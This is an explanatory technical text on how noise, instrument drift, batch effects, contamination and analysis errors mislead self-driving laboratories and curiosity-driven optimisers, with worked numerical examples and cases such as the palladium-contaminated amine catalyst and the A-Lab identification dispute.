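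Running the same condition several times in a row can make a laboratory seem more precise than it is. For instance, if a little of each sample stays in the tubing, repeating identical samples will hide the contamination, because the residue is the same as the next sample. Volk and Abolhasani recommend running a randomly chosen condition before each replicate, which is closer to what happens in a real campaign.

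They also simulated the effect of imprecision on a search with six inputs, using noise with a standard deviation of 0, 0.1 or 0.2. In ten runs at each level, more noise led to worse results and larger errors in the model. They argue that running more experiments often cannot make up for poor precision.

One standard deviation for the whole laboratory is enough to compare machines, but it does not protect against a curiosity trap, which depends on how noise differs between conditions. Replicates at several conditions, including those with the highest and lowest expected readings, would be more useful. If a laboratory splits its work among several supposedly identical machines, as in *Noise-Aware Optimization in Nominally Identical Manufacturing and Measuring Systems* (2025), it would need noise estimates for each machine.

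The form of the noise matters as well as its size. In *Bayesian Optimization for Intrinsically Noisy Response Surfaces*, van Beek (2025) varies the form of the noise, among other factors, and warns against simply transferring methods developed for computer simulations to physical experiments, which are noisy and have tighter budgets. If an assay's readings usually scatter by 0.02 OD but occasionally jump by 0.5, their standard deviation describes neither the ordinary readings nor the jumps. If the laboratory publishes the individual replicates, others can see both.

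## Drift and batch effects: errors that depend on when and where a sample was measured

A detector that slowly loses sensitivity hardly changes between consecutive replicates, so they seldom reveal the loss. Measuring samples in random order spreads this drift over all the results. A self-driving laboratory, however, decides the order as it goes and often stays in one region of experimental conditions for a while before moving to another. Time and conditions then change together, which statisticians call confounding, and drift in the instrument looks like a difference between regions.

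### How drift turns into a false difference

Suppose a laboratory studies two regions, A and B, whose samples all have a true signal of 100. It measures A in runs 1 to 10 and B in runs 41 to 50, with other regions in between. The detector loses 0.2% of its original response per run, so it reads 100.0 in run 1, 98.2 in run 10, 92.0 in run 41 and 90.2 in run 50. The average is 99.1 for A and 91.1 for B, so B looks 8% weaker only because it was measured later.

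If single readings scatter by 1 unit, the false difference is about 18 times its standard error of 0.45, so it would easily pass as real.

A different order would have prevented most of the false difference. Alternating between A and B for 20 runs would have reduced it to 0.2. Measuring in the order A, B, B, A cancels steady drift completely because both regions then have the same average measurement time. Dividing all 50 runs equally among five regions in random order would have left a typical false difference of 1.3 between two regions. The rest of the drift would have appeared as extra scatter within each region, which the laboratory could measure and average out. However, an adaptive laboratory cannot randomize the full sequence in advance because it chooses experiments as it goes.

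Drift can also hold an error-seeking algorithm in one place. Suppose the algorithm measures one stable sample n times in a row and predicts each reading from the average of all the earlier ones. The average lags behind the failing detector, so the next reading misses the prediction by

0.2 × (n + 1) / 2

units. The miss is 1.1 units after ten readings and 4.1 after forty. Random noise keeps the error at a constant floor, but steady drift makes it grow for as long as the algorithm stays.

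The reducible variance of a Gaussian process with fixed settings does not have this problem, because it doesn't depend on the measured values. For the same reason, it gives no warning of drift, and the variance at A and B shrinks as usual while the map acquires a false difference of 8%. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) therefore argues that laboratories have to detect drift through measurements and cannot infer it from the optimiser's confidence.

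### What reference samples recover

A reference sample is a stable sample with a known signal that the laboratory measures repeatedly. In the example, the laboratory could measure one before run 1 and after every tenth run. If the reference sample's true signal is also 100 and the extra measurements cause no wear, the six readings would be 100, 98, 96, 94, 92 and 90, apart from noise. The laboratory draws straight lines between these points to estimate the detector's response at each run as a fraction of its starting value, then divides each sample reading by that fraction. Both regions then average about 100.

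The reference readings are noisy too. The table shows the remaining error in the difference between B and A if every reading scatters by 1 unit.

| Reference readings | Extra runs | Error in the difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.0, always in the same direction |
| One at the start and one at the end | 2 (4%) | 1.2, random |
| One at the start and after every ten runs | 6 (12%) | 1.1, random |
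| Four at the start and after every ten runs | 24 (48%) | 0.7, random |

Two references work almost as well as six here, but only because the drift is steady. The four in between are useful for checking whether the drift is steady. If the detector had lost 10% all at once after run 25, correcting with a straight line from the first reference to the last would leave a false difference of about 2 between A and B. References every ten runs would correct both regions fully, although the runs next to the jump would still be wrong by about 5%.

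In the dye laboratory, six references would add about half an hour to a four-hour campaign, which is a small delay for protection against an 8% error. But when there is hardly any drift, correcting for it adds more error than it removes. If the detector lost only 0.01% per run, the false difference would be 0.4, and the correction would introduce a random error of 1.0. Every sample corrected with the same noisy reference reading shares its error, so a poor correction creates a small batch effect. Fitting a smooth curve to all the references reduces this problem.

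The reference must also be more stable than the instrument. If it fades in light or absorbs water, the laboratory will wrongly adjust accurate readings. Two references made of different materials offer some protection, because they are unlikely to degrade at the same rate, while a detector fault should affect both.

### When to stop and recalibrate

Recalibration resets the instrument instead of correcting its readings afterwards. A laboratory that used only recalibration to keep the error below 1% would have to recalibrate the detector in the example every five runs.

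*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* recommends a trigger that the laboratory sets before the campaign, such as a limit on a control chart, which plots the reference readings in order. When a reading crosses the limit, the laboratory should:

1. stop choosing experiments;
2. quarantine all the data collected since the last valid check;
3. recalibrate, and measure the references again before resuming;
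4. report which records it rejected and whether leaving them out changes the conclusions.

The alarm in the example sounds when the reference reads below 97, which is three standard deviations below its starting value. The reference has a 16% chance of triggering the alarm after run 10, when its expected value is 98, and an 84% chance after run 20, when its expected value is 96. The most likely outcome is therefore an alarm after run 20 and a quarantine of runs 11 to 20. Runs 1 to 10 would stay in the dataset, even though the detector had lost nearly 2% by the end of them, because that drift was too small for the first check to detect reliably.

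A fixed schedule wastes time when an instrument is stable and gives too little protection when it is not. *Accelerated Materials Discovery through Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization of Real-World Indentation Workflows* (2025) describes a schedule that adapts. A nanoindenter presses a hard tip into a surface and calculates hardness from the depth. If the apparatus is still settling thermally, the tip moves on its own, and

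measured depth = true depth + measurement time × drift rate

Drift shifts the measured indent depth in one direction instead of adding scatter. A drift of 0.1 nanometres per second over 30 seconds adds 3 nanometres, which would make a 300-nanometre indent look 1% too deep and the material about 2% too soft. The usual remedy is to wait a fixed 80 seconds for the drift to die down. Adjusting the wait to the drift rate kept the surrogate model as accurate as the fixed wait did, and cut total measurement time by up to half when drift was mild. Strong drift required longer waits, so the adjustment saved less time.

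Few self-driving laboratories seem to have tested such methods. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* finds that systematic demonstrations of drift-aware strategies are still rare. According to *Self-Supervised Calibration of Scientific Instruments Using Physical Consistency Constraints* (2026), most AI methods for running scientific facilities assume the detectors are already calibrated.

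### Time and instrument state as model inputs

A laboratory can also let the surrogate model learn the drift. The simplest version adds a function of time to the true value:

y = q(x) + r(t) + ε

Here r(t) is the instrument's shift at time t. If the instrument loses a percentage of its signal, as in the example, the same formula applies to the logarithm of the reading. A Gaussian process can estimate q and r together, but it can separate them only if the data include similar recipes measured at different times.

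In the example, the readings don't show whether the 8-unit difference belongs to q or to r, so the model divides it according to its prior assumptions. If it assumes that regions differ by about 10 units and the instrument drifts by about 2, it assigns 96% of the difference, or 7.7 units, to the regions, so adding time to the model has hardly helped. But if the laboratory measures region A again in run 51, the reading will be about 90 instead of the earlier 99. Since the recipe is the same, the model must assign this fall to the instrument, and region B then no longer looks weak.

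An algorithm that measures wherever q(x) is most uncertain will rarely return to region A, where uncertainty is already low. A return visit is valuable for what it reveals about all the other regions, but a score calculated for one recipe at a time omits that value. The laboratory therefore has to schedule these visits itself.

Another approach is to fit the surrogate model only to the most recent measurements, using a sliding window, as *Data Driven Drift Correction For Complex Optical Systems* (2025) does. This suits an optimiser that has to track a moving optimum, but it is much less suitable for a curiosity-driven laboratory, because the model's uncertainty rises again in every region whose data have left the window. If the laboratory needs 50 measurements to cover its space but the window holds 40, the algorithm will keep returning to the same regions and never finish.

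Drift over time often has a more direct cause, such as the age of a lamp, the amount of source material left or the humidity. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* recommends recording these variables and, if one reproducibly affects the results, giving it to the surrogate model as context. The algorithm may use the variable to make predictions but must not treat it as a setting it can choose. Otherwise it might request a measurement with a new lamp because it has little data on new lamps.

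### A calibration layer on every sample

Some conditions differ from one sample to the next, so a separate reference cannot capture them. In *A Machine Learning Approach Capturing Hidden Parameters in Autonomous Thin-Film Deposition*, Zheng, Blake and colleagues (2024) dealt with this by measuring each sample early in its growth.

Their machine evaporates silver in a vacuum chamber and lets it condense on glass. Slight differences in the glass surface or the residual gas change how the first few atomic layers form, which affects the finished film. To find out how much, they grew 24 films with the same settings for 5,000 seconds each. They then measured how much laser light each film reflected, as a share of the total it reflected or let through. At a wavelength of 817 nanometres, this share had a standard deviation of 0.061 across the films.

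Much of the variation was already visible after 1,000 seconds. A straight-line fit using the early reflection at 689 nanometres predicted the final value with a typical error of 0.032 and explained about 72% of the variance between supposedly identical films.

Every later sample therefore began with a calibration layer, grown for 1,000 seconds at a fixed temperature. The machine measured the layer's reflection and fed the result to a Gaussian process, along with growth temperature, time and wavelength. After nine films at preset temperatures, the algorithm chose the temperatures for eight more, each time selecting the one with the greatest total uncertainty per second of growth, given the calibration reading of the sample already in place. The average uncertainty then levelled off at 0.032. Zheng and colleagues attribute the remaining uncertainty to measurement noise and to hidden conditions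 that the layer does not capture.

This shows that noise is irreducible only for a given set of inputs. The calibration reading makes most of the variance predictable. Without that reading, a scatter of 0.061 would look like chance, and a score that counts noise would reward it.

The trained system then made films with a requested reflection. For five targets at single wavelengths, it needed two attempts on average, and its predictions were off by 0.025. A control system needed 3.6 attempts and was off by 0.062. However, the control lacked both the calibration layer and the algorithm's choice of temperatures (all 17 of its training films used preset ones), so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. The 24 identical films are better evidence for the calibration layer.

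For two harder targets that specified two wavelengths each, the system needed six attempts. It also abandoned five samples after the calibration layer because the model predicted that no settings could reach the target on them. The reported average of 2.3 attempts over all seven targets excludes these samples, and including them raises it to 3.0.

The layer adds 1,000 seconds to growth times of roughly 4,100 to 22,800 seconds. It cannot reveal problems that arise later in the growth, but it records the state of the chamber and the glass when they matter most.

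### A large error that did not change

Updating the model after every measurement may seem like enough protection. The best evidence comes from a simulation of microfluidic laboratories, which use tiny channels to make droplets of a chosen size. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (Zhang, 2026) simulated these laboratories by replaying experiments from six public tables. In each of 107 tests, a model trained on other devices, fluids or laboratories had to find an experiment whose result was within 10% of a target.

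Zhang then multiplied every reading by 0.8 or by 1.2. The table gives the average number of measurements that three strategies needed.

| Strategy | Correct readings | 20% too low | 20% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update the model after every reading | 2.80 | 3.24 | 3.25 |
| Never update the model | 3.79 | 5.16 | 4.50 |
| Never update a model that already knows all the correct results | 1.23 | 7.28 | 5.81 |

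The updating strategy needed about 16% more measurements. The model that started with perfect information performed worst once the readings were wrong, because it repeated the same error. Updating is valuable when an instrument and a model disagree.

But although Zhang calls the error in this test drift, it was constant from the first reading to the last. A constant factor does not affect comparisons within a campaign, because a droplet that is twice as large still reads twice as large. The model has to learn only one number, so a few readings are enough. If the factor had changed during the search, early and late readings of the same droplet would have differed. The result therefore does not show that updating protects a laboratory from a detector that loses sensitivity over time.

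The simulation also multiplied the target by the same factor, as if the faulty instrument had measured the target too. In a laboratory that wants droplets of exactly 100 micrometres, the target doesn't change with the instrument's error. If the instrument reads 20% too high, the search will finish just as quickly but produce droplets of 83 micrometres.

### What instrument records can recover

A laboratory that kept no references may hope to reconstruct the drift from old files. In *Beyond FAIR Data*, Kalinin, Slautin and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the history of a scanning probe microscope from about 118,000 images and spectra saved between 2023 and 2026.

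The files did not record probe changes, so the team looked for sudden changes in the stored calibration values, such as the stiffness of the cantilever. With a threshold of 25%, it found 360 periods of stable calibration. The median period contained 45 measurements, so a campaign of 50 runs could easily span two probes. A threshold of 15% gives 489 periods, and no threshold can detect the replacement of a probe by a nearly identical one.

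The order of the samples caused a more serious problem, because users had studied one material for weeks or months before moving on to another. An apparent trend over the years may therefore reflect a change in the microscope or a change of material. Kalinin and colleagues conclude that nobody can correct this afterwards, especially since about 80% of the files do not identify the material. A self-driving laboratory can create the same confounding within a day.

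Kalinin and colleagues propose that instruments keep a continuous record, an "instrument trace", of calibrations, failed operations and the environment. Linked records would describe the history of each sample and the reason for each decision. Such records can help explain errors, and they can also suggest hypotheses to test. Kalinin and colleagues cite a study that searched the records of 8,470 robotic experiments on perovskite crystals and found that the results depended on humidity. The researchers then ran 1,296 targeted experiments, deliberately varying the amount of water, to test whether traces of it were responsible.

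### Batch effects and the model with a batch term

Drift changes gradually, while a batch effect changes in steps. For recipe i in batch j, the usual model is

yᵢⱼ = q(xᵢ) + bⱼ + εᵢⱼ

where bⱼ is the batch's shift. A laboratory may need separate terms for plate, day, reagent lot and machine, and another for position on the plate, since wells at the edge lose more water than those in the middle.

In a Gaussian process, the batch term changes the noise matrix R by replacing the zero entry for each pair of readings from the same batch with σ_b², the variance of the batch shifts. The model therefore no longer treats 40 readings from one plate as 40 independent pieces of evidence about the level of the signal. If plates typically shift by 0.05 OD, the average of a plate is uncertain by at least 0.05 OD, however many wells it has.

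Without this term, batch effects can keep a prediction-error score high. Suppose the algorithm fills each plate with recipes from one region. Whenever it returns to a region, all the readings on the plate will differ from the predictions by about 0.05 OD or more in the same direction. Forty wells that all read higher than expected look like strong evidence of something new, and the readings on the next plate will be off by a different amount.

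### Randomisation, blocking and shared controls

Three methods from classical experimental design keep batch shifts apart from real differences.

**Randomisation** assigns recipes to plates, wells and machines by chance. The shifts still affect the readings, but they no longer favour particular recipes.

**Blocking** gives every batch the same mix of recipes. If every plate contains both recipes A and B, subtracting A's result from B's on the same plate cancels that plate's shift.

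Shared controls allow comparison between batches that have no other samples in common. If the same control reads 1.00 on one plate and 1.05 on the next, the difference estimates the shift between the plates.

*A lipidomic dataset for epidemiological studies of acute myocardial infarction* describes a study of blood fats that used all three. The researchers divided their samples into 72 plates, matched for the donors' age, sex, ethnicity and study centre, and for the time since the survey. Each plate held 80 samples, four blanks to reveal contamination, and 12 reference samples from a common serum pool. The instrument drifted slightly over the first few plates and more after that. Because the plates were so similar in composition, the drift could not create a false difference between groups of donors.

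These researchers had all their samples before they filled the first plate. An adaptive laboratory chooses the recipes for each plate after measuring the previous one, so it cannot balance the plates in advance. It can still shuffle the recipes within each plate, but it needs shared controls to compare measurements across plates.

### Why a plate of favourites cannot be corrected afterwards

Suppose the first plate holds 40 recipes from across the search space, with an average reading of 1.00. The algorithm then fills the second plate with only the 40 new recipes it ranks highest, and they average 1.15. The table shows three explanations that fit these averages equally well. For each one, it gives what a control with a true value of 1.00 would have read on the second plate if the first plate had no shift.

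| True average of the favourites | Shift of the second plate | Average reading | Control reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 | 0 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| 1.00 | +0.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 1.30 | −0.15 | 1.15 | 0.85 |

Without a control, the last column cannot be filled in. Adding any constant to the true values and subtracting it from the shift leaves the readings unchanged, so no statistical method can distinguish a change in the true values from a shift in the measurement without further assumptions.

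Some corrections have that assumption built in. A common one subtracts each plate's average from its readings, which is reasonable if all plates contain similar mixtures. Here it would make the favourites' average equal to the first plate's and erase any real improvement between them. The favourites are also unrepresentative and too much alike. *Progress and new challenges in image-based profiling*, a review of screens that photograph cells after treating them with drugs or altering their genes, warns that normalising by the whole plate can hide biological signals when its wells have either problem.

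The surrogate model can partly solve this problem. If some of the favoured recipes closely resemble recipes from the first plate, the model can predict their values, and the differences between the predicted and measured values can be used to estimate the shift. But a curiosity-driven algorithm picks recipes that the model cannot predict well, and these are the least useful for estimating the shift.

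A few control wells per plate are enough to prevent the problem, but some error remains. If fresh control wells have a standard deviation of 0.04 and each plate has k of them, the estimated difference between the two plates' shifts has a standard error of 0.04 × √(2/k). That is 0.057 with one control well per plate, 0.028 with four and 0.014 with sixteen. The review also stresses that this kind of normalisation needs enough control wells.

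A single control recipe shows how far the readings have shifted at only one level. If it reads 1.05 instead of 1.00, the plate may have added 0.05 to every reading or multiplied every reading by 1.05. A recipe with a true value of 2.00 would read 2.05 in the first case and 2.10 in the second. The lipid study addressed this by diluting its reference serum to several strengths.

A laboratory can also remeasure earlier samples in a new batch. *Multi-omics Analysis of a Fecal Microbiota Transplantation Trial* analysed blood serum in two batches and measured 18 samples in both. It divided each shared sample's first reading by its second, then multiplied the second batch by the median ratio, which one spoiled sample hardly changes. A self-driving laboratory could do the same with a handful of old recipes that gave low, middling and high results, provided it can store the samples or prepare them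 again reliably.

### Controls in biological campaigns

Active-learning campaigns in biology use such controls, but not routinely. *A data-driven evaluation of optimization techniques in cell culture media* observes that Bayesian optimisation rarely includes the reference recipes needed to detect plate effects, batch differences or drift. The method often measures nearby points repeatedly, which makes the model more robust to noise, but those points do not replace a true control.

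*Active learning-assisted directed evolution*, a protein-engineering study, is one exception. It divided every variant's yield by the yield of the original protein on the same plate before training the model. The ratio removes any factor that affects the whole plate, but it also passes on errors in the control. If the original protein reads 5% too low on one plate, every variant there looks about 5% better.

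Zournas, Incha and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning-led semi-automated medium optimization reveals salt as key for flaviolin production*, provide the most detailed record. They engineered a soil bacterium to make flaviolin, a coloured compound, and varied 12 or 13 ingredients of its growth medium to find the recipe that produced the most. In some rounds the algorithm also chose media because the model was uncertain about them. Each round took three days and used one 48-well plate, which held either 15 recipes in triplicate or 11 in quadruplicate. The remaining three or four wells, 6 to 8% of the plate, always held the original medium.

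Over five or six rounds, the control changed by no more than about 10%. In the first campaign, its coefficient of variation was 6.7%, even though the team had deliberately varied the control's ingredients by 10%. The best new medium in that campaign raised absorbance, which the team used as a proxy for flaviolin, by 148%. A plate shift of the size seen in the controls could not account for that increase. An unusually good batch of reagents is also an unlikely explanation, because different people got similar results when they repeated the protocol a year later with fresh stock solutions.

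The controls would have been less useful for judging small effects. If single wells vary by 6.7%, the averages of four wells on each of two plates will often differ by 5% through chance alone, and a real shift of less than about 10% could go unnoticed.

The layout also left position effects unchecked. In the first campaign's early rounds, the four replicates of each medium sat side by side in one half of a row, and the control was always in the same corner. Suppose growth fell by 2% from each column to the next. A medium in columns 1 to 4 would appear 8% better than the same medium in columns 5 to 8, while the replicates of each would agree fairly well. The control would look stable because it would be wrong by the same amount on every plate. Placing the replicates at random would reduce the typical false difference to about 3%, and the gradient would show up as scatter among the replicates.

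Zournas and colleagues filled one whole plate with a single medium, which is the most direct test for gradients across the plate. They used it to choose the number of replicates, and found that three or four usually gave an error below 10%. A strong gradient is therefore unlikely, but a laboratory interested in differences of a few per cent would need to map any weaker one.

### Machines that are identical only in name

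Laboratories that run several machines in parallel also face batch effects from differences between the machines. *Noise-Aware Optimization in Nominally Identical Manufacturing and Measuring Systems* compares three 3D printers of the same brand and model, with serial numbers close together. In earlier work with such printers, the researchers found variations of up to 3% within one machine and up to 11% between machines.

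In the new study, the researchers printed the same 25 combinations of settings three times on each of the three printers and weighed the parts. Printer 1 made the lightest parts on average and printer 3 the heaviest, and printer 3's part weights also varied the most. To compare two printers, the researchers used the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of their part weights, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The gap was 0.83 between printers 1 and 3, and 0.47 between the most similar pair.

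The researchers then searched for the settings that would give each part its intended weight. When they pooled the data and optimised all three printers together, individual printers kept missing the target, and the prediction errors stopped falling or rose. When they optimised each printer separately, all three approached the target. The researchers warn that differences between machines can bias Bayesian optimisation unnoticed if the model does not account for them.

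Separate models are a safe choice for tuning three printers, but exploring a material with them takes many measurements, because each machine's model has to learn the whole space from that machine's data alone. If the machines differ mainly by a constant, a shared function with a shift for each machine would need far fewer. This works only if the scheduler does not assign all the recipes in one region of the space to one machine. If printer 3 made all the parts with thick layers, any tendency it had to make heavier parts would look like an effect of the thick layers. Assigning recipes at random, and printing one common recipe on every machine in each round, would separate the effect of the printer from the effect of the recipe.

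The printers also showed a direct sign of drift. Parts that a printer made one after another generally varied more than parts it made together, probably because the machine and its surroundings changed in between. A comparison of machines is therefore valid only for a while, so *Noise-Aware Optimization in Nominally Identical Manufacturing and Measuring Systems* recommends repeating it periodically.

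## Contamination and other artifacts that repeat

Repeating a recipe on another plate or machine exposes errors specific to one plate or machine. Errors in the ingredients, the robot's program or the software that interprets the data recur in every repeat, so a signal that replicates may still be an artifact, even though it is unlikely to be a fluke.

Suppose that 80% of the surprising readings in a screen are flukes, 10% are real effects and 10% are repeatable artifacts. If flukes pass an independent retest 2.3% of the time, and real effects and artifacts always pass, one retest raises the share of real effects among the remaining readings from 10% to 46%. A second raises it to almost 50%. Further retests can't raise it above 50%, because they don't separate real effects from artifacts.

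### Palladium in a metal-free reaction

The clearest case comes from chemistry in which people chose all the experiments. The Suzuki reaction joins two carbon-based molecules and nearly always needs palladium, an expensive and toxic metal, as its catalyst. In early 2021, a group led by Hai-Zhu Yu and Hua-Jian Xu reported that an amine, a nitrogen-containing organic compound, could replace palladium.

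In *Identifying palladium culprits in amine catalysis*, Avanthay, Bedford and colleagues (2021) made the amine by the published method in several academic and industrial laboratories. All eleven test reactions with it gave the product, with measured yields between 27% and more than 99%. For one of these reactions, the chemists received the amine as a blind sample.

The reaction did make the product, but the amine did not catalyze it. The published recipe for making the amine uses palladium, and some of the metal remains in a very stable compound that stays with the amine through purification. Every laboratory that followed the recipe therefore reproduced both the contamination and the result.

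Yu and Xu's group had looked for palladium in two sensible ways, and both gave false negatives. They treated the amine with a scavenger, a material that captures the metal, but it captures this palladium compound only slowly and partially. They also measured the palladium content by mass spectrometry and found less than 1 part per billion. That test requires breaking the sample down chemically first, and their treatment was too mild. With a harsher treatment, Avanthay and colleagues found 7,500 micrograms per gram, which is more than seven million times as much and nearly half of the palladium used to make the amine.

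In the decisive experiment, Avanthay and colleagues made the amine with copper or iron instead of palladium, and none of seven test reactions gave any product. They also used an electric current to remove metal from a contaminated sample of the amine. It gave a 78% yield before the treatment and no product afterwards, even at five times the dose.

The news magazine Chemistry World reports that four teams refuted the claim in three studies. One study, *Revisiting the amine catalysed cross coupling*, also implicates traces of phosphorus compounds left over from making the amine. Chemists had reason to be suspicious, because a "metal-free" Suzuki reaction reported in 2003 was later found to be catalysed by about 50 parts per billion of palladium in a commercial reagent. Yale Scientific notes that traces on a dirty stir bar could be enough. Copper can also act as a hidden catalyst, according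 to the review *Trace Palladium and Copper as Hidden Catalysts in Cross-Coupling Reactions*.

Yu and Xu had also reported amines that worked less well, and Avanthay and colleagues suggest that these may have retained less palladium. If so, a self-driving laboratory searching for better amines could have trained a surrogate model that predicted the yield of each new amine correctly by learning how well amines retain palladium. The model's falling prediction error would have looked like progress in understanding catalysis.

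### Carry-over and assay interference

Carry-over is material from one sample that reaches the next. If 1% of a dark dye mixture reading 3.00 OD stays behind and mixes with a pale one that should read 0.05, the pale mixture will read about 0.08, or 60% too high. A robot that repeats the two samples in the same order will get the same wrong value every time.

Contamination may come from a mistake in the robot's program. *AEGIS* (Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested software that looks for such errors on 24 programs for a common pipetting robot. Thirteen had a fault planted in them, and the other 11, supposedly correct, came from the manufacturer's tutorials and protocol library. Two of those 11 reused a pipette tip where they should have taken a fresh one. No algorithm chose experiments in this study, but many self-driving laboratories use the same model of robot.

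Reusing a tip can also spoil the control that should reveal the problem. A test that copies DNA normally includes a control well with no DNA to copy, which should give no signal. If the robot fills that well with a tip that has touched DNA, the control also gives a signal in every run.

Assay interference occurs when something other than the quantity of interest produces or suppresses an assay's signal. In a drug screen that measures an enzyme's activity by fluorescence, a compound that itself fluoresces can seem to activate the enzyme, and one that absorbs the light can seem to inhibit it. Fresh samples on other plates give the same result because the compound itself causes the interference. Chemically similar compounds often interfere in the same way, so a surrogate model may fit a smooth and convincing trend to the artifact.

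*TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) describes a real example from an open laboratory notebook, in which a protein test on lung muscle cells gave readings that came from the soap in the buffer, not from the cells. The benchmark contains 52 research problems based on such records. The AI agent under test designs experiments without a curiosity score, and a second agent simulates the laboratory by returning results from the laboratory's records or from calculations fitted to them.

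In one of these problems, a sugar assay on oyster tissue reads about 30% too low because a one-microlitre transfer delivers only about 70% of the sample. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water, ruled them out, and never tested the transfer itself.

Opus 5.5 scored zero on 16 of the tasks that required experiments. Its most common error, made in seven of the 16, was accepting an explanation without testing it against an alternative. More measurements seldom helped, and when Wan and Zhu doubled the budget for eight failed runs that had used at least 90% of it, only two succeeded.

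### When the software misreads a good measurement

Errors can also enter after measurement. One of Wan and Zhu's problems comes from a self-driving laboratory that used Bayesian optimisation to choose recipes for silica nanoparticles, then measured the particles by X-ray scattering. In some rounds, the records had swapped samples, so measurements were listed under the wrong recipes. The agent's task is to restore the correct pairs before anyone retrains the optimisers. Measuring a mislabelled sample again would give the same curve, and the software would attach it to the same wrong recipe.

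The best-known dispute over automated analysis concerns the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) originally reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

The A-Lab identifies its products by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays most strongly at angles that depend on the spacing of its atoms, so each crystalline compound, or phase, produces its own pattern of peaks. A neural network proposes which phases are present. A second program then uses Rietveld refinement to adjust models of the crystals until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. If the target makes up no more than half of the product, an algorithm may choose a new recipe to increase the yield, rather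 than to find something surprising or novel.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined the published patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 products that the paper listed as full successes:

| Problem | Products affected |
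|---|---|
| The fit is very poor, often missing strong peaks | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit is not the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are in the predicted order | 24 |
| The compound is correct but already known | 3 |

The most common problem concerns how different metals are arranged in a crystal. In an ordered compound, each metal has its own positions, while in a disordered one the metals are mixed at random. The A-Lab's targets came from calculations that can represent only ordered compounds, but many of those targets have known disordered versions.

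One target was an ordered oxide with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. It should produce an extra peak near 21.1 degrees, but the measured pattern lacks one. The product's atomic spacing is also about a quarter of the way from that of pure magnesium oxide to that of pure nickel oxide. This is what one would expect of a random mixture in these proportions, a kind of material chemists have studied for years.

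Another target contained lead, tin and antimony. Its ordered and disordered versions have almost identical diffraction patterns because X-rays barely distinguish tin from antimony, so repeating the same scan, even on fresh samples, would not show which version had formed. Leeman and colleagues could fit the data with two known compounds, and they argue that anyone claiming a new material has to explain why known materials do not fit equally well. They worked from digitised graphs and do not present their fits as definitive.

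Szymanski and colleagues have since re-analysed the patterns by hand. Their 2026 *Author Correction* upholds 36 of the 40 reported successes and classes the other four as inconclusive. It also explains that "novel" was intended to mean new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. The amended paper reports 36 successes out of 57 targets, after removing one compound that had been in the training data by mistake.

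The two sides partly answer different questions. Szymanski and colleagues count a disordered version of a target as a success, and they report that the 36 patterns fit satisfactorily only if the model includes the target. Leeman and colleagues ask whether the data prove that a new, ordered compound was made. The correction supports the claim that the A-Lab can make requested compositions, but it no longer supports the original impression that the lab had discovered dozens of materials new to science. In Chemistry World, the chemist Susan Latturner said that the software had wrongly identified a different composition as a new compound because it did not allow for atoms mixing.

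The A-Lab's confidence estimate could not rule out such errors. It was the share of 100 Monte Carlo dropout runs that gave the most common answer, with random parts of the neural network switched off in each run. These runs are a kind of technical replicate. They all rely on the same training patterns, so they can all make the same mistake.

A wrong identification can also end or narrow a search, whereas a curiosity trap prolongs it. The A-Lab stops working on a target once its software reports that the target makes up most of a product. It also keeps a database of the reactions it has observed and skips recipes whose outcome it can infer, which can shrink the search by up to 80%. One misidentified intermediate could therefore eliminate recipes that the laboratory has never tried.

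Later projects check their identifications more thoroughly. *The Precursor Genome* (2026), an A-Lab dataset, contains 1,950 automated refinements. Experts redid those they judged incorrect and scored the reliability of each result. For the 240 syntheses in *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026), a diffraction specialist compared the automated fits with alternative ones. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) shows one pattern fitted with and without the target compound. Adding the target improved the fit and accounted for several peaks that the other phases did not.

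Software can also compare alternatives. *Dara* (2025) presents a program that tests several combinations of phases against each pattern, and *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026) describes its use in the later A-Lab for air-sensitive materials. But such a program can identify only structures in its database, and it cannot distinguish two structures with the same pattern.

Running more analyses on the same data has a similar limit. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two AI agents the same health survey data and asked one to find a link between vitamin D and depression and the other to find none. Using defensible methods, the first found a statistically significant link (p = 0.0006), and the second found no evidence of one (p = 0.855). The test shows that a plausible analysis can support either conclusion, but not how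 often honest analyses disagree, because the agents had opposite instructions. Fa and Culjak therefore call for new experiments for which the rival explanations predict different results.

### How each curiosity score responds

None of these laboratories used a curiosity score, but an example shows how such scores would respond to contamination. Suppose a dye mixture has a true absorbance of 1.00 OD, its readings scatter by 0.02, and a contaminant adds 0.50 when present. The surrogate model uses the correct scatter of 0.02 but does not account for the contaminant. The table compares a contaminant that is always present with one that appears in a fifth of the samples.

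| Score | Always present | Present in one sample in five |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Falls to about 0.02 OD | Stays at about 0.20 OD |
| Reducible variance, fixed settings | Falls as usual | Falls as usual |
| Bayesian surprise after ten readings | About 0.05 nats | About 16.5 nats when the contaminant appears |
| Learning progress on fresh readings | High at first, then near zero | Soon near zero |
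| Novelty of outcome | High until similar results are in the archive | The same, or high for longer if the added amount varies |

If the contaminant is always present, the model soon learns to predict 1.50 OD, and its prediction error falls just as it would for a real effect. The mixture is not a curiosity trap, but the laboratory now treats a false result as settled, and no score based on error or uncertainty will make it retest the mixture.

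An intermittent contaminant can trap an error-seeking algorithm just as noise does. If a fifth of the readings are near 1.50 and the rest near 1.00, the typical error stays ten times larger than the ordinary scatter. Partly failed pipetting steps could have the same effect, and they are easy to miss. In a live test by Setty and colleagues, a camera system in its default mode detected three of five planted faults with red dye, three of five with yellow and none of five with water.

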